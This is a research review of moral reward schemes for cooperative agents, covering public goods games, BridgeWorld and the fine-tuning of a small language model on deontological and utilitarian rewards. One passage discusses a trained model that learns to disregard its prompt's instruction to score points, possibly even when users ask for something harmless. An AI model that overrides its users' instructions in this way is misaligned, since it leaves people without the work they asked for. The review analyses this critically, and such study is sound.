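Apt and Schäfer (2011) published an equivalent threshold in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. It is the smallest multiple of total welfare that a designer must add to every player's payoff to make the best outcome for the group a Nash equilibrium. For this public goods game, the threshold is (1 − r/n)/(r − 1), which gives 0.5, 1.25 and 1.81 for the three group sizes. Their numbers are higher because total welfare includes the player's own payoff, so adding it also increases the weight on the player's own points. Apt and Schäfer note that the formula fits experiments with people, in which free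 riding increases with group size and decreases as r rises.

Larger groups can require less altruism. Apt and Schäfer also analyse a prisoner's dilemma for n players, in which each cooperator incurs a cost and gives the full benefit to every other player. A published software fix is an example, since a new user does not make it less useful to the others. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the necessary weight on the others' total payoff is 0.33 for two players, 0.11 for four and 0.02 for sixteen. Before choosing a weight, a designer needs to know whether additional players share a fixed benefit or each receive the full benefit.

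Some older methods resemble these weighted sums. One is inequity aversion, which *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* (2024) lists among earlier methods. Another is social value orientation, which rewards a chosen balance between an agent's own payoff and the payoffs of others.

### A harder signal to learn from

Contributing raises the utilitarian reward by 0.5 points at any group size, but each additional player makes this effect harder for the agent to detect. This is because the reward also rises by 0.5 whenever another player contributes, and the agent cannot tell from the reward which player caused the rise.

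Suppose the other players contribute at random half the time, as they would early in training. Each of them then shifts the total by 0.25 points in one direction or the other. These shifts partly cancel out, so the typical variation, or standard deviation, is 0.25 times the square root of n − 1. A selfish agent has the opposite experience, because the loss from contributing grows while each other player's choice affects it less:

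| Players | Utilitarian: gain from contributing | Utilitarian: variation caused by others | Selfish: gain from keeping the point | Selfish: variation caused by others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.18 |

A utilitarian agent that averaged its rewards would have to try each move about 2(n − 1) times before the difference of 0.5 was twice its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. That is about two trials of each move in a pair and 30 in a group of sixteen, where a selfish agent would usually need only one. In a mixed group, the selfish members would therefore tend to settle on free riding before the utilitarian members had learned to contribute.

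Thirty trials are a small part of a 10,000-round run, but early luck can have lasting effects, as it did for the utilitarian pairs in the 2023 experiments when exploration was low. In a group of sixteen, the utilitarian reward is between 16 and 24 points whatever the agent does, so an untried move with an estimate of 0 looks far worse than any move the agent has tried. Subtracting a constant from the reward would help with this problem but wouldn't reduce the variation. Dividing the sum by n wouldn't help with the variation either, because it shrinks signal and noise equally.

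A designer who knows the rules of the game can remove the noise completely. After each round, the program calculates what the total would have been if the agent had kept its point, and subtracts this from the actual total. The agent's reward is then 0.5 for contributing and 0 for keeping the point. In this game, the noise-free utilitarian reward is therefore the same as a kindness reward with a bonus of 0.5. The two would differ in a game where the value of a contribution depended on what the others did.

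### Which cooperators a rule protects

The kindness reward needs no change for a larger group because it depends only on the agent's own move. If the agent also earns game points, the bonus has to exceed 1 − r/n, which is always less than 1, so a bonus of 1 point is enough for any number of players. The agent remains as easy to exploit as before. If one kindness agent contributes in a group with fifteen free riders, it ends with 0.09 points and each free rider ends with 1.09.

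The deontological penalty that Tennant and colleagues used for betraying a cooperator is harder to extend to groups, because the agent responds to all the other players with a single move, and some of them may have cooperated while others defected. The designer could apply the penalty if any of the others cooperated in the previous round, if most did, or only if all did.

| The penalty applies if | Chance among 4 random players | Chance among 16 random players | Rule-followers needed to keep one another contributing in a group of 16 |
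|---|---|---|---|
| Any other player contributed | 87.5% | Over 99.9% | 2 |
| Most others contributed | 50% | 50% | 9 |
| All others contributed | 12.5% | 0.003% | 16 |

Under the first version, two agents that follow the rule oblige each other to contribute indefinitely, however many free riders are in the group. Neither can retaliate against the free riders without also defecting against the other, whereas in a pair the rule permits retaliation against a defector.

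Under the strictest version, one persistent free rider releases everyone else from the obligation to contribute. Accidental defections would do the same in about 32% of rounds, even if all sixteen agents try to contribute and defect only through 5% exploration. The majority version tolerates accidents, but it fails when eight agents follow the rule and eight free ride. Each follower then sees only seven contributors among the other fifteen agents, so the penalty no longer applies.

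A proportional penalty would avoid a sharp cut-off. Suppose an agent that keeps its point loses 3 points times the share of others who contributed, on top of its usual game payoff. In a group of sixteen, it then does better to contribute once five of the others have done so. People respond to the group as a whole in a similar way in such games. But keeping a point does less harm to each other player in a larger group, depriving them of 0.09 points in a group of sixteen compared with 0.75 in a pair, and free riders lose as much as contributors. It isn't obvious that this is still a betrayal, or that it deserves the same penalty.

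The equality reward is easier to extend to larger groups, but it has a much weaker effect there. One natural version divides the average payoff difference between all pairs of players by twice the average payoff and subtracts the result from 1. For two players, this gives the original formula. In a pair, one free rider reduces the score from 1 to 0.6. In a group of sixteen where everyone else contributes, one free rider reduces it only to 0.96, so an equality agent in a large group has little incentive to stop free riding.

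### Virtues instead of a fixed bonus

Stenseke (2022), in *Artificial virtuous agents in a multi-agent tragedy of the commons*, trained agents in a larger society, though not with any of the rewards above. In his simulation, BridgeWorld, 100 agents live on a central island and food grows on one of four surrounding islands. Every day each agent crosses a bridge, collects 1.25 units of food if it has picked the right island, returns and eats 1 unit. The food moves every four days. An agent that chose islands at random would find food on one day in four and eventually starve, so agents depend on each other for information.

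The agents also depend on each other for rescue, because each crossing carries a 10% chance of falling into the water. An agent that falls in calls for help from the others on the same bridge, and a rescuer may drown too. Hungry agents can also beg for food. In each case, another agent decides whether to help, and helping either leaves the helper worse off or brings it no direct benefit.

Each agent has three virtues, each represented by a number between −1 and +1. Courage runs from cowardice to recklessness, generosity from selfishness to selflessness, and honesty from deceit to truthfulness. An agent tells others where the food is if its honesty is above 0 and lies if it is below 0. It gives food to beggars if its generosity is above 0. For each fallen agent, the program draws a random stream level between −1 and +1, and a potential rescuer attempts the rescue only if its courage is higher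 than that level.

After each response, the agent checks whether its action brought it closer to a goal that Stenseke chose in advance and calls eudaimonia, Aristotle's word for flourishing. If it did, the program moves the relevant virtue further in its current direction by a learning rate of 0.1; otherwise, it moves the virtue the other way. New agents replace those that die, and their virtues are the average of two randomly selected agents' virtues or, in 5% of cases, random.

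Two of the printed rules seem to contradict their purpose. Taken literally, the learning rule would make an agent with a courage of −0.3 less courageous after others praised it for an easy rescue. The begging formula makes generous agents beg more, but according to the text, selfish agents beg more. The program may not follow the printed rules in these cases.

Stenseke compared three goals. Selfish agents valued only their own food and safety. Praise-and-blame agents sought praise from others, who praised rescuers, givers and truth-tellers. The third type had a hybrid goal that he calls selfish/selfless. In some runs, agents could also copy the virtues of a more successful agent with the same goal. The death rates are averages from ten runs of 1,000 days:

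| Goal | Death rate | Death rate with copying |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish/selfless | 1.84 | 1.80 |
| Praise and blame | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| No learning | 2.45 | Not tested |
| Selfish | 3.04 | 4.08 |

These rates are probably daily deaths divided by five, as in Stenseke's graphs. About ten agents fall into the water each day and selfish agents learn to rescue nobody, so a selfish population must lose about ten a day to drowning alone. Multiplying the rates by five gives about 15 deaths a day for selfish agents, 11 for praise-and-blame agents and 9 for the hybrid.

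The praise-and-blame agents did only slightly better than agents that learned nothing, which surprised Stenseke. He explains that praise encouraged reckless rescues and excessive giving, while among the agents without learning, the most self-sacrificing died before they could pass on their virtues. A rescue attempt succeeds with probability (1 − stream level)/2, and a failed attempt kills the rescuer as well as the drowning agent. Attempts therefore save more lives than they lose only when the stream level is below 0, so the best courage for the population is 0. Agents with a courage of 1 attempt every rescue and succeed half the time. They lose one rescuer for every agent they save, so as many agents drown as in a population that never attempts a rescue.

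A kindness reward for rescuing would have produced the same recklessness, because it gives the same bonus in calm water and in a flood. Stenseke's courage can take the danger into account, and a designer can easily inspect its value. It also comes closer than any of the two-player rewards to Aristotle's idea that virtue lies between extremes. But agents find that middle only if their goal leads them to it, and praise and blame did not lead them there.

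Stenseke anticipates the objection that his agents are really consequentialists because they learn from outcomes. He replies that an agent acts from its character rather than from a calculation of outcomes. That describes the program correctly, but a trained Q-learning agent also acts from stored numbers that past rewards have shaped. The difference is that Stenseke's three numbers apply across many situations, while a table of Q-values has a separate entry for each state and move.

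Unlike players in a public goods game, agents in BridgeWorld never make one joint decision. As Stenseke points out, the damage builds up over many individual choices. The population was always 100 agents, all with the same goal. He expects free riders to exploit selfless agents in a mixed population, but he did not test this. He suggests public goods games and the prisoner's dilemma as next steps.

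### Prosocial agents at a fishing pond

When players decide how much to take from a shared resource, mixing selfishness with concern for others may not fully prevent overuse, however strong that concern is. Apt and Schäfer find an infinite threshold for the tragedy of the commons. For example, when a fishing community's total catch is at its best level, a slightly larger catch by one boat barely changes the total benefit but still raises that boat's income. Any agent that puts extra weight on its own payoff will therefore take slightly too much.

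Players whose rewards give only partial weight to the group's total payoff can still achieve most of the highest possible total. Suppose sixteen players share a pond, and every unit of fish is worth 1 minus the total catch. In equilibrium, selfish players would get only 22% of the highest possible total value. If each player's reward were its own payoff plus the total payoff, the group would get 91%.

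Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, use the same form of reward, own payoff plus λ times total welfare, to ask whether good rules can make prosocial agents unnecessary. Mechanism design is the study of rules and incentives that lead self-interested players to good outcomes. Huang and colleagues argue that contracts cannot cover every situation, and they prove that in such cases selfish agents lose some welfare under any available contract. The proof assumes that, in some of the situations a contract cannot tell apart, none of the best outcomes is an equilibrium for selfish agents. The loss follows almost immediately from this assumption, so the argument's strength depends on how often the assumption holds for real contracts.

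Their experiments included a pond where a group of language-model agents fished for several months. The researchers instructed selfish agents to maximise their own payoff and prosocial agents to maximise the group's total catch, but did not train the agents on λ. The agents fished without a contract, with an informal agreement, or with a contract enforced by a program. The fish regrew at a fixed rate in half of the 900 runs and at a randomly varying rate in the other half.

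The group's total gain was 119.6 higher (with a 95% margin of 41.1) at the highest of six prosociality settings than at the lowest, and the fish stock lasted about four months longer. Informal agreements raised the gain by only about 30. Enforced contracts lowered the gain by 28 when regrowth was fixed and made no clear difference when regrowth was random. The agents often wrote catch limits far below what the pond could sustain and renegotiated in only 12% of the rounds in which a contract was inefficient.

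The large prosocial effect is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers told the prosocial agents to pursue almost exactly what the experiment measured. The result shows that language models can act on this aim at a shared pond, but not whether agents would learn to do so from a reward. Huang and colleagues leave training to future work and suggest the moral rewards of Tennant and colleagues as one method.

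Huang and colleagues also estimated the λ that best explains each model's choices in two-player games without instructions to be prosocial. The estimates were near 0 for four of the five models and at least 4.1 for GPT-4o. By Apt and Schäfer's formula, a λ of 2 would be enough for a public goods game of any size with r = 1.5. It is unknown whether a model would show the same λ in a larger group.

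The theory assumes that all agents share the same λ, and the researchers warn that even one defecting agent can make cooperation collapse. They suggest that agents might inspect each other's code before agreeing to cooperate. They also cite a proof that a similar form of altruism does harm in some traffic-like games, where no single action is always cooperative.

### Trained cooperators in larger teams

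Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, trained their agents and varied the group size, but used imitation instead of a moral reward. They fine-tuned a language model, Qwen3-14B, on cooperative arguments written by a larger model. They kept only examples in which the larger model cooperated on principle whatever the opponent did, and excluded any in which it reasoned in terms of retaliation.

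The trained model then joined a team of untrained copies. Two teams played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and before each round each team discussed its choice and took a majority vote. In teams of five, one trained member raised cooperation from 24.8% to 62.2%, and a team of five trained members cooperated 95.6% of the time. When Hsing and colleagues let the trained member state its vote but not argue for it, cooperation was only 38%. A single agent trained with the same method on arguments for defection reduced cooperation among untrained agents of another model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, from 62% to 13%.

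Larger teams were easier to influence. In two test scenarios, teams of five with one trained member had cooperation rates of 36% and 80%, while teams of ten and fifteen with one trained member had rates between 98% and 100%. Hsing and colleagues think an argument reaches more listeners in a larger team, and those it convinces then repeat it. Part of the increase may have another cause, since cooperation also rose with team size when no member was trained, from 32–38% in teams of five to 52–60% in teams of fifteen.

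These results are consistent with the thresholds for the public goods game. The dilemma still had two sides however large the teams were, and a member could not keep a private point while the rest of the team lost out. Adding members added voters and listeners but did not shrink each member's share of the benefit from cooperating.

Another test used a public goods game in which players chose how much to contribute. As the number of trained agents rose from zero to four, the average contribution of the untrained agents rose from 58.5 to 73.4. The first trained agent raised that average by 7.3, and the fourth by only 1.6. An agent could profit from free riding in this game, and the effect was much smaller than in the team votes.

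None of these experiments trains agents on a moral reward while varying only the number of players in the game. Even the sixteen agents that Tennant and colleagues trained in 2024 played in pairs. To fill this gap, researchers could use the public goods game with r = 1.5 and train agents in groups of two, four and sixteen, rewarding each agent with its own payoff plus 0.6 times the others' total. If the agents learn to maximise this reward, they should contribute in the two smaller groups but stop in the largest, where the weight on others' payoffs would have to exceed 0.64. Agents trained on the full sum of payoffs should contribute in all three groups, and a failure to do so in the largest would suggest that the noisier signal had impeded learning.

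## Fine-tuning a small language model on moral rewards

The agents in the earlier experiments knew nothing at the start, so their behavior came only from their rewards and chance. A language model's choices already depend on the text it was trained on, and it can read instructions. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant and colleagues tested whether moral rewards can still change those choices. They used Gemma2-2b-it, an open model from Google with about two billion parameters and some training in following instructions. They chose a small model because many agents that run on people's own devices will probably use small models.

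### One training step

Each training episode starts from a random pair of previous moves. If the model defected and its opponent cooperated, for example, the prompt shows the 3/0/4/1 matrix, followed by the scores of 4 points for the model and 0 for its opponent, and an instruction to choose the move that would bring the "highest possible score in points". Here "action1" means cooperate and "action2" means defect, but the prompt doesn't explain this or mention the prisoner's dilemma, because the researchers wanted the model to make a decision rather than repeat text about the game from its pretraining data.

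The model gives its two-token answer. In the main experiment its opponent plays tit-for-tat, so in this example the opponent now defects in return. The model's reward depends on which of four rewards the researchers are using:

| Answer | Game | Deontological | Utilitarian | Game plus deontological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| action1 (cooperate) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| action2 (defect) | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
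| Anything else | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 |

Only the game reward favours defecting here.

After five games, PPO updates the model by comparing the reward for each answer with the predicted reward. Suppose the model chose action1 with a probability of 0.40 and received a higher reward than predicted. With a typical limit of 20% per update, raising that probability above 0.48 would not increase PPO's objective any further. The penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour starts with a weight of 0.2, which the software then adjusts.

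Updating all two billion parameters would take a lot of memory, so the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a correction to each weight matrix. Each correction is the product of two much thinner matrices. A matrix with 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns contains 4 million numbers, but a correction of rank 64, the rank used here, requires only 256,000. The researchers trained about 5% as many parameters as the original model has, on a single graphics processor.

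The researchers trained a model with each reward for 1,000 episodes, or only 5,000 games against tit-for-tat, and repeated every experiment with five random seeds. They had first tried other names for the moves, payoffs from 0 to 100, and penalties of up to 100 points for illegal answers, and kept the combination that made training most stable. In about one in six early runs, the model never produced a legal answer, and they excluded those runs from the analysis.

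### Four rewards against tit-for-tat

| Reward | Behaviour learned against tit-for-tat | Change when the opponent is also a learning model |
|---|---|---|
| Game | Defects almost always | Similar |
| Deontological | Almost never defects after cooperation, and prefers to cooperate in general | Similar |
| Utilitarian | Cooperates, which leads to mutual cooperation | Slightly more defection |
| Game plus deontological | Cooperates about half the time, but avoids defecting after cooperation | Slightly more defection |

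The selfish model made the same mistake as the selfish Q-learning agents of 2023, which was to defect against tit-for-tat. If both players have just cooperated, always cooperating with tit-for-tat earns 15 points over the next five games, while always defecting earns 8. Tennant and colleagues call the model's behaviour a Nash equilibrium against tit-for-tat, but a player would score more over the five games by cooperating at least until the last one.

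The way the software assigns credit may be the cause. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) used the same software library and calculated PPO's comparison for each token within a single answer. If the game experiment did the same, rewards from later games did not count towards an earlier answer, and the model learned to play each game as if it were the last. The researchers chose tit-for-tat as a good "teacher" of retaliation and reciprocity, but a model that gets no credit for later games can't learn that defecting leads to lower rewards later, when the opponent retaliates.

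Short-sighted learning would also explain the results for the combined reward, which favours copying the opponent's last move in any single game, so that two tit-for-tat players face each other. If the random starting moves are both cooperative, they keep cooperating, and if both are defections, they keep defecting. In the other half of episodes, they take turns exploiting each other. On average, the model cooperates in half of its moves, as in the experiment. A more patient model would have accepted one bad round to escape mutual defection, since cooperating from then on earns 12 points over five games and continued defection earns 5.

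The deontological model's general preference for cooperation is harder to explain. As with the neural networks of 2024, the penalty for defecting against cooperators may have made defection less likely in every situation. The model also gets little practice with defectors, because a tit-for-tat opponent soon cooperates if the model always does. In that case, only about one prompt in five shows a defection by the opponent, always near the start of an episode.

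The researchers report that the utilitarian model learned more slowly. One likely reason is that its reward is harder to interpret, since it can score 4 after either move, while the deontological model loses 3 points only after defecting.

None of the four rewards represents virtue ethics, although Tennant and colleagues discussed it in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment*. The 2023 kindness reward could have filled this gap, but it would probably have produced the same behaviour as the utilitarian reward, because both favour the same move in every round with this payoff matrix. The equality reward would have been more informative, since it requires the model to match its opponent's next move. Against tit-for-tat, that means repeating its own last move, whether it cooperated or defected.

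### Two models learning together

When two models learned at the same time, the utilitarian and combined rewards led to slightly more defection than they did against tit-for-tat. Tennant and colleagues mention the general problem that each model faces an opponent whose behaviour keeps changing. They also had to cut each episode from five games to three to fit two models into memory, so each model learned from 3,000 games instead of 5,000.

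A changing opponent makes the utilitarian reward harder to predict. Tit-for-tat repeats the model's own last move, which appears in the prompt, so the model can in principle predict its opponent's next move. Another learning model is less predictable, and its current move changes the utilitarian reward by 2 points, as much as the model's own move does. The deontological reward doesn't have this problem, because it depends only on the opponent's previous move. This difference fits the results for these two rewards. But the game reward depends even more on the opponent's current move, which changes it by 3 points while the model's own move changes it by only 1, and the selfish models still learned to defect.

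With the combined reward, a defection by one model also frees the other from the penalty in the next game. Early in training both models defect for no particular reason, so each can often gain an extra point by defecting. Tit-for-tat, by contrast, defects only after the model has defected, apart from the random start.

The smaller number of games may explain the difference just as well. Training a model against tit-for-tat with three games per episode would test this. If defection rose by the same amount, the second learner would not be the cause.

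### Random and fixed opponents

The paper's appendix also plots training against opponents that move at random, always cooperate or always defect, but gives no percentages and does not discuss the curves. The reward formulas predict the following best moves for a model that considers only the current game, once the random starting moves no longer matter:

| Opponent | Game | Deontological | Utilitarian | Game plus deontological |
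|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | Defect | Cooperate after cooperation, otherwise either | Cooperate | Copy the opponent's last move |
| Always cooperates | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Always defects | Defect | Either | Cooperate | Defect |

An opponent that always cooperates is a poor training partner for a moral model because all three moral rewards favour the same constant answer. A random opponent is better because it often cooperates and often defects, whatever the model does. With an opponent that always defects, the deontological penalty can apply only in the first game of an episode, and only if the random starting moves include cooperation by the opponent. Both conditions are met in one game in ten, so the model gets little chance to learn the rule.

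### Switching a selfish model to a moral reward

In another experiment, Tennant and colleagues trained the model on the game reward for 500 episodes and then on the deontological or utilitarian reward for another 500. They call this "unlearning" a selfish strategy, by which they mean changing the model's priorities rather than deleting what it knows. Both moral rewards made the model more cooperative, whether its opponent was tit-for-tat or a second learning model. It still cooperated less than models trained on a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes, but it behaved similarly to them in later tests.

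The gap in training is hard to interpret because the switched models had only half as much moral training. Comparing them with the purely moral models at episode 500 would be fairer. If those were already more cooperative, the selfish phase must have slowed the switched models down.

The random starting moves probably matter a great deal for the deontological reward. A selfish model that always defects against tit-for-tat soon faces constant defection, so the penalty for betraying a cooperator no longer applies. Because every episode starts with random moves, about one prompt in five still shows that the opponent cooperated, which gives the model about 500 chances over 500 episodes to lose points for defecting. In a single long game, the model might hardly ever have received the penalty and could have gone on defecting.

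The utilitarian reward applies in every game, but a model that almost always defects rarely finds out that cooperating would bring a higher reward. The deontological model doesn't need to try cooperation, because its penalty comes directly after the wrong move. Moral reward varied a lot for the models that switched to the utilitarian reward, which the researchers attribute to generally slower learning under this reward.

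Tennant suggests in a blog post about the paper that developers could use the method on models that turn out to behave badly. Tennant and colleagues acknowledge there that this requires access to the model's weights. A company that only rents a model over the internet may not have that access.

### An instruction to score points

The researchers prompt the model to get the highest score even when they are training it on a moral reward. In any single game, the utilitarian reward therefore trains the model to do the opposite of the prompt's literal instruction, and so does the deontological reward whenever the opponent has just cooperated. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) assume that the prompt and the fine-tuning together give the agent its goal, but with the moral rewards the two give it different goals.

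Against tit-for-tat, the conflict depends partly on how far ahead the player looks, because a patient player who wants points should also cooperate. But the prompt gives no information about how the opponent plays or how many games are left. Against an opponent that always defects, the conflict is complete, because the utilitarian reward trains the model to accept 0 points every time in answer to a question about how to score the most.

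The training results are too weak to show that the model has acquired a value strong enough to override an instruction. They are also too weak to support Tennant's claim, in the 2026 invited talk *Between Rules and Reasoning*, that agents trained by combining formal principles with reinforcement learning "internalize moral goals" and do more than follow rules. The payoff matrix and the instruction were the same in every prompt, so the model did not need either to predict its reward. A utilitarian model could collect the highest possible reward by always answering action1, without adding up any payoffs, and the same answer would also satisfy the deontological rule.

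The model may therefore have learned to ignore the instruction rather than to reject it for a moral reason. A model with a moral value should depart from its instructions only when that value is at stake, but one that has learned to disregard part of the prompt might also do so when a user asks for something harmless. To tell the two apart, researchers could vary the instruction, asking for the lowest score, the best result for both players or simply a choice. They could also train a selfish model on prompts that ask it to help both players. If it learned to defect just as quickly, the wording probably had little effect on training.

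Tennant and colleagues tested whether the names of the moves affected the result by swapping their meanings and training the model on the game reward again. The model cooperated slightly more at first but still ended up defecting almost always. They did not report the same test for the moral rewards, where a bias toward "action1" could have made cooperation easier to learn.

The researchers also tried to test whether a prompt could replace fine-tuning. They told the original model to care about one of the two moral values, but it could not give legal answers with or without this instruction, so the comparison failed. With a larger model that followed the answer format, researchers could test whether one sentence about morality works as well as 1,000 episodes of training.

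*MoralReason* criticises the experiment for rewarding only the final answer, which leaves the model's reasoning hidden. That description is fair, since the prompt tells the model not to explain itself. But asking for reasons would not guarantee that the model gave its actual reasoning. The method in *MoralReason* gives a model 0.3 points for each word from a list associated with the chosen moral theory, up to 2 points. A model trained this way may use the vocabulary of duty because it earns points, just as Gemma may answer "action1" for that reason.

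### Explicit rewards and human preferences

Developers usually shape a language model's values with human preference data. People compare pairs of answers, and developers either train a reward model to predict those choices or train the language model on the comparisons directly. Tennant and colleagues object that this approach lacks a stated principle, that the data are expensive, that human preferences are inconsistent, and that the people who provide them may not be representative. A model may appear to share its users' values while only imitating them, and its developers might not notice until people are using it. With an explicit moral reward, developers can at least read the goal they are training for.

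The researchers could not predict the deontological model's general preference for cooperation from its goal alone, and discovered it only by watching the model play. The experiment did not include a model trained on preference data, so it provides no direct evidence that explicit rewards are cheaper than preference data or produce more reliable behaviour.

Explicit rewards also require someone to define the moves and payoffs for each new environment, whereas people can compare written answers on almost any subject. For the prisoner's dilemma, one small table is enough. For an assistant that negotiates meeting times, a designer would have to put a number on each person's inconvenience and decide whether colleagues outside the conversation count. The deontological rule needs no payoffs, but somebody must still decide what counts as betraying a cooperator. A single designer making these decisions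 is not obviously more representative than a group of paid raters.

*Moral Intrinsic Rewards for Automated Alignment of LLM Agents*, a workshop version of the study, recommends training across many diverse environments as a next step, so that agents learn more general moral behaviour. This would add to designers' work, because they would have to specify the moral reward again for each environment unless they found a rule that applies unchanged everywhere.

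Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*, accept that fixed rewards are simple and cannot adapt to different users' preferences. They propose combining fixed rewards with learned reward models. The fixed reward would provide a foundation that everyone can inspect, and the learned part would adjust the model to a particular user's moral preferences.

A problem arises when the fixed principle and the user's learned reward model disagree. Suppose the designer adds their rewards together, and the learned model scores exploiting an opponent 5 points higher than cooperating. A fixed penalty of 3 points would still leave exploitation 2 points ahead, so the principle would fail to serve as a foundation. A larger penalty would prevent this, but the designer would have to know in advance how strongly the learned model might favour exploitation. Making the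 principle an absolute limit would avoid that calculation but sacrifice some of the flexibility sought in *A Roadmap for Human-Agent Moral Alignment*.

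## Does the trained model carry its behaviour to other games?

Every prompt in the fine-tuning experiment contained the same payoff matrix, so a model could earn its moral reward without using the payoffs. Tennant and colleagues therefore also tested the models on four other matrices. The utilitarian model cooperated in every game, including one where cooperating makes both players worse off. The deontological model almost never defected against a cooperator in any of them, but its rule does not depend on the payoffs, so this is weaker evidence of moral understanding than it may seem.

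### Four new matrices

Each trained model played ten episodes of five rounds in each game, and every episode began with random previous moves. The opponent moved at random, so the model had to respond to varied histories. The researchers renamed the moves "action3" (cooperate) and "action4" (defect) to rule out a habit of repeating the names used in training. The layout of the prompt and the instruction to score as many points as possible stayed the same.

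These are the payoffs of the four new games, with the model's points first:

| Game | Both cooperate | Model alone cooperates | Model alone defects | Both defect | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 | 8, if both cooperate |
| Chicken | 2, 2 | 1, 4 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 5, if exactly one defects |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 | 5, if the moves match |
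| Defective coordination | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 | 8, if both defect |

In Bach or Stravinsky, two people want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Neither choice is kinder, so "cooperate" is only a label for the first move. In defective coordination, the label is misleading because the players do best when both "defect".

A utilitarian agent should always cooperate in the stag hunt, where cooperating raises the players' total payoff from 3 to 8 against a cooperator and from 2 to 3 against a defector. In Chicken it should do the opposite of what it expects its opponent to do, while in Bach or Stravinsky and defective coordination it should match its opponent. In defective coordination, mutual defection produces a total of 8, mutual cooperation produces 2, and a mismatch produces 0, so the agent should defect unless the probability that its opponent cooperates is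 above 0.8.

The example prompts printed in the paper contain a mistake that may have affected the test. In all five games, the sentence about the previous round gives the model 4 points and its opponent 0 after the model alone defected, which are the scores for the prisoner's dilemma. In the stag hunt the scores should be 3 and 0, and in defective coordination both players should get 0. If the test code has the same mistake, the prompts for every new game still included scores from the prisoner's dilemma. The code is public, so this is easy to check.

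### Regret that no model could avoid

The researchers measured moral regret, which is the highest moral reward attainable in a game minus the moral reward the model received. For the utilitarian reward, they adjusted the regret because the maximum total differs across the five games.

Even a perfect utilitarian has some regret against a random opponent, because it cannot know what the opponent will do. The next table shows the average total per round for two simple strategies. It takes the highest total in the matrix as the best attainable reward and expresses regret as a share of it:

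| Game | Total if the model always cooperates | Total if it always defects | Regret from always cooperating | Lowest average regret possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 17% | 17% |
| Stag hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 | 31% | 31% |
| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 | 10% | 10% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Defective coordination | 1 | 4 | 88% | 50% |

These calculated values match the pattern that Tennant and colleagues report. The utilitarian model's regret was lower in Chicken than in the prisoner's dilemma and higher in the other three games, with the highest in defective coordination. But in the stag hunt and in Bach or Stravinsky, no strategy could have done better against a random opponent, so the higher regret in those two games does not indicate poor transfer.

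Always cooperating is also the best strategy in Chicken against this opponent, so a model that maximises the total and a model that always picks the first move get the same average result in four of the five games, all except defective coordination. Fixed opponents would have made the test more informative. For example, against an opponent that always cooperates, a utilitarian should defect in Chicken and cooperate in Bach or Stravinsky.

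### Cooperating when it hurts everyone

In defective coordination, the utilitarian model still cooperated almost every time. The two players' total is 2 when the random opponent also cooperates and 0 when it defects. The maximum is 8, so the average regret is 7 points per round. Tossing a coin would produce an average total of 2.5 instead of 1, so the model does worse than chance by the standard it was trained on. Two copies of the model playing each other would get 1 point each per round instead of a possible 4.

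The model's cooperation does not help the opponent either. Both players average 0.5 points per round when the model cooperates and 2 when it defects. Self-interest, the welfare of the pair and the instruction in the prompt all favour defecting.

The most likely explanation is that the model learned "cooperate" rather than "maximise the total". Tennant and colleagues offer a similar explanation, since mutual cooperation was always the best outcome in training. They also suggest that the model may be unable to take its opponent's previous move into account. This limitation could not explain the failure in defective coordination, because a random opponent's last move does not help predict its next one, and defecting is better on average whatever the history.

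Playing as if against another tit-for-tat opponent could justify the model's cooperation only when the model had cooperated in the previous round. Tit-for-tat would then cooperate, so cooperating would produce a total of 2 and defecting would produce 0. If the model had just defected, tit-for-tat would defect, and the utilitarian choice would be to defect again for a total of 8. Half of the episodes began with a prompt in which the model had just defected, and it seems to have cooperated then as well. Even after cooperating, a model that took later rounds into account would accept one bad round to move a tit-for-tat opponent to mutual defection.

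The model may have carried from game to game a preference for whichever move is listed first in the table, rather than a tendency to cooperate. In defective coordination, nothing in the prompt marks the first move as cooperative, and a model that had learned to help its opponent would have chosen the second.

### A rule that ignores the matrix

The deontological model had very little regret by its own standard in all five games. It almost never defected after its opponent cooperated, and it mostly defected after its opponent defected. During training it had generally cooperated, but its reward doesn't specify how to respond to a defector, and it had met few defectors.

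With a penalty of 3 points, a model that always defects against a random opponent loses an average of 1.5 points per round, and one that tosses a coin loses 0.75. A model that always cooperates loses nothing, which is why the utilitarian model did as well on this measure as the deontological one.

These numbers are the same in every matrix, so the deontological model could succeed without responding to the change in payoffs. However, its choice depends on the opponent's last move, so it does more than favour one move. This dependence carried over to new names and new numbers.

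The transferred behaviour may not be moral. In defective coordination, the rule requires the model to answer the opponent's first move with the first move, although the second would be better for both players on average. The model's regret stays close to zero because the designer still labels the first row of the table "cooperate". For a person who followed a norm against betrayal, the norm would no longer serve its purpose in this game.

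Tennant and colleagues also tested models that had trained against another learning model instead of tit-for-tat. The results followed the same pattern with slightly more noise.

### Names and positions

In all five matrices, the cooperative move stands in the first row and the first column and has the lower number in its name. The new names in the main test therefore left the model several clues that had nothing to do with payoffs. The researchers changed some of these clues in further tests:

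| Change to the prompt | Clues that stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Row order, column order, lower number for cooperating | Same pattern as with the training names |
| Training names with swapped meanings | Row order and column order | Models kept choosing the names they had learned |
| Columns reversed, new names | Row order, lower number | Mostly similar choices |
| Rows reversed, new names | Column order, lower number | Mostly similar choices |
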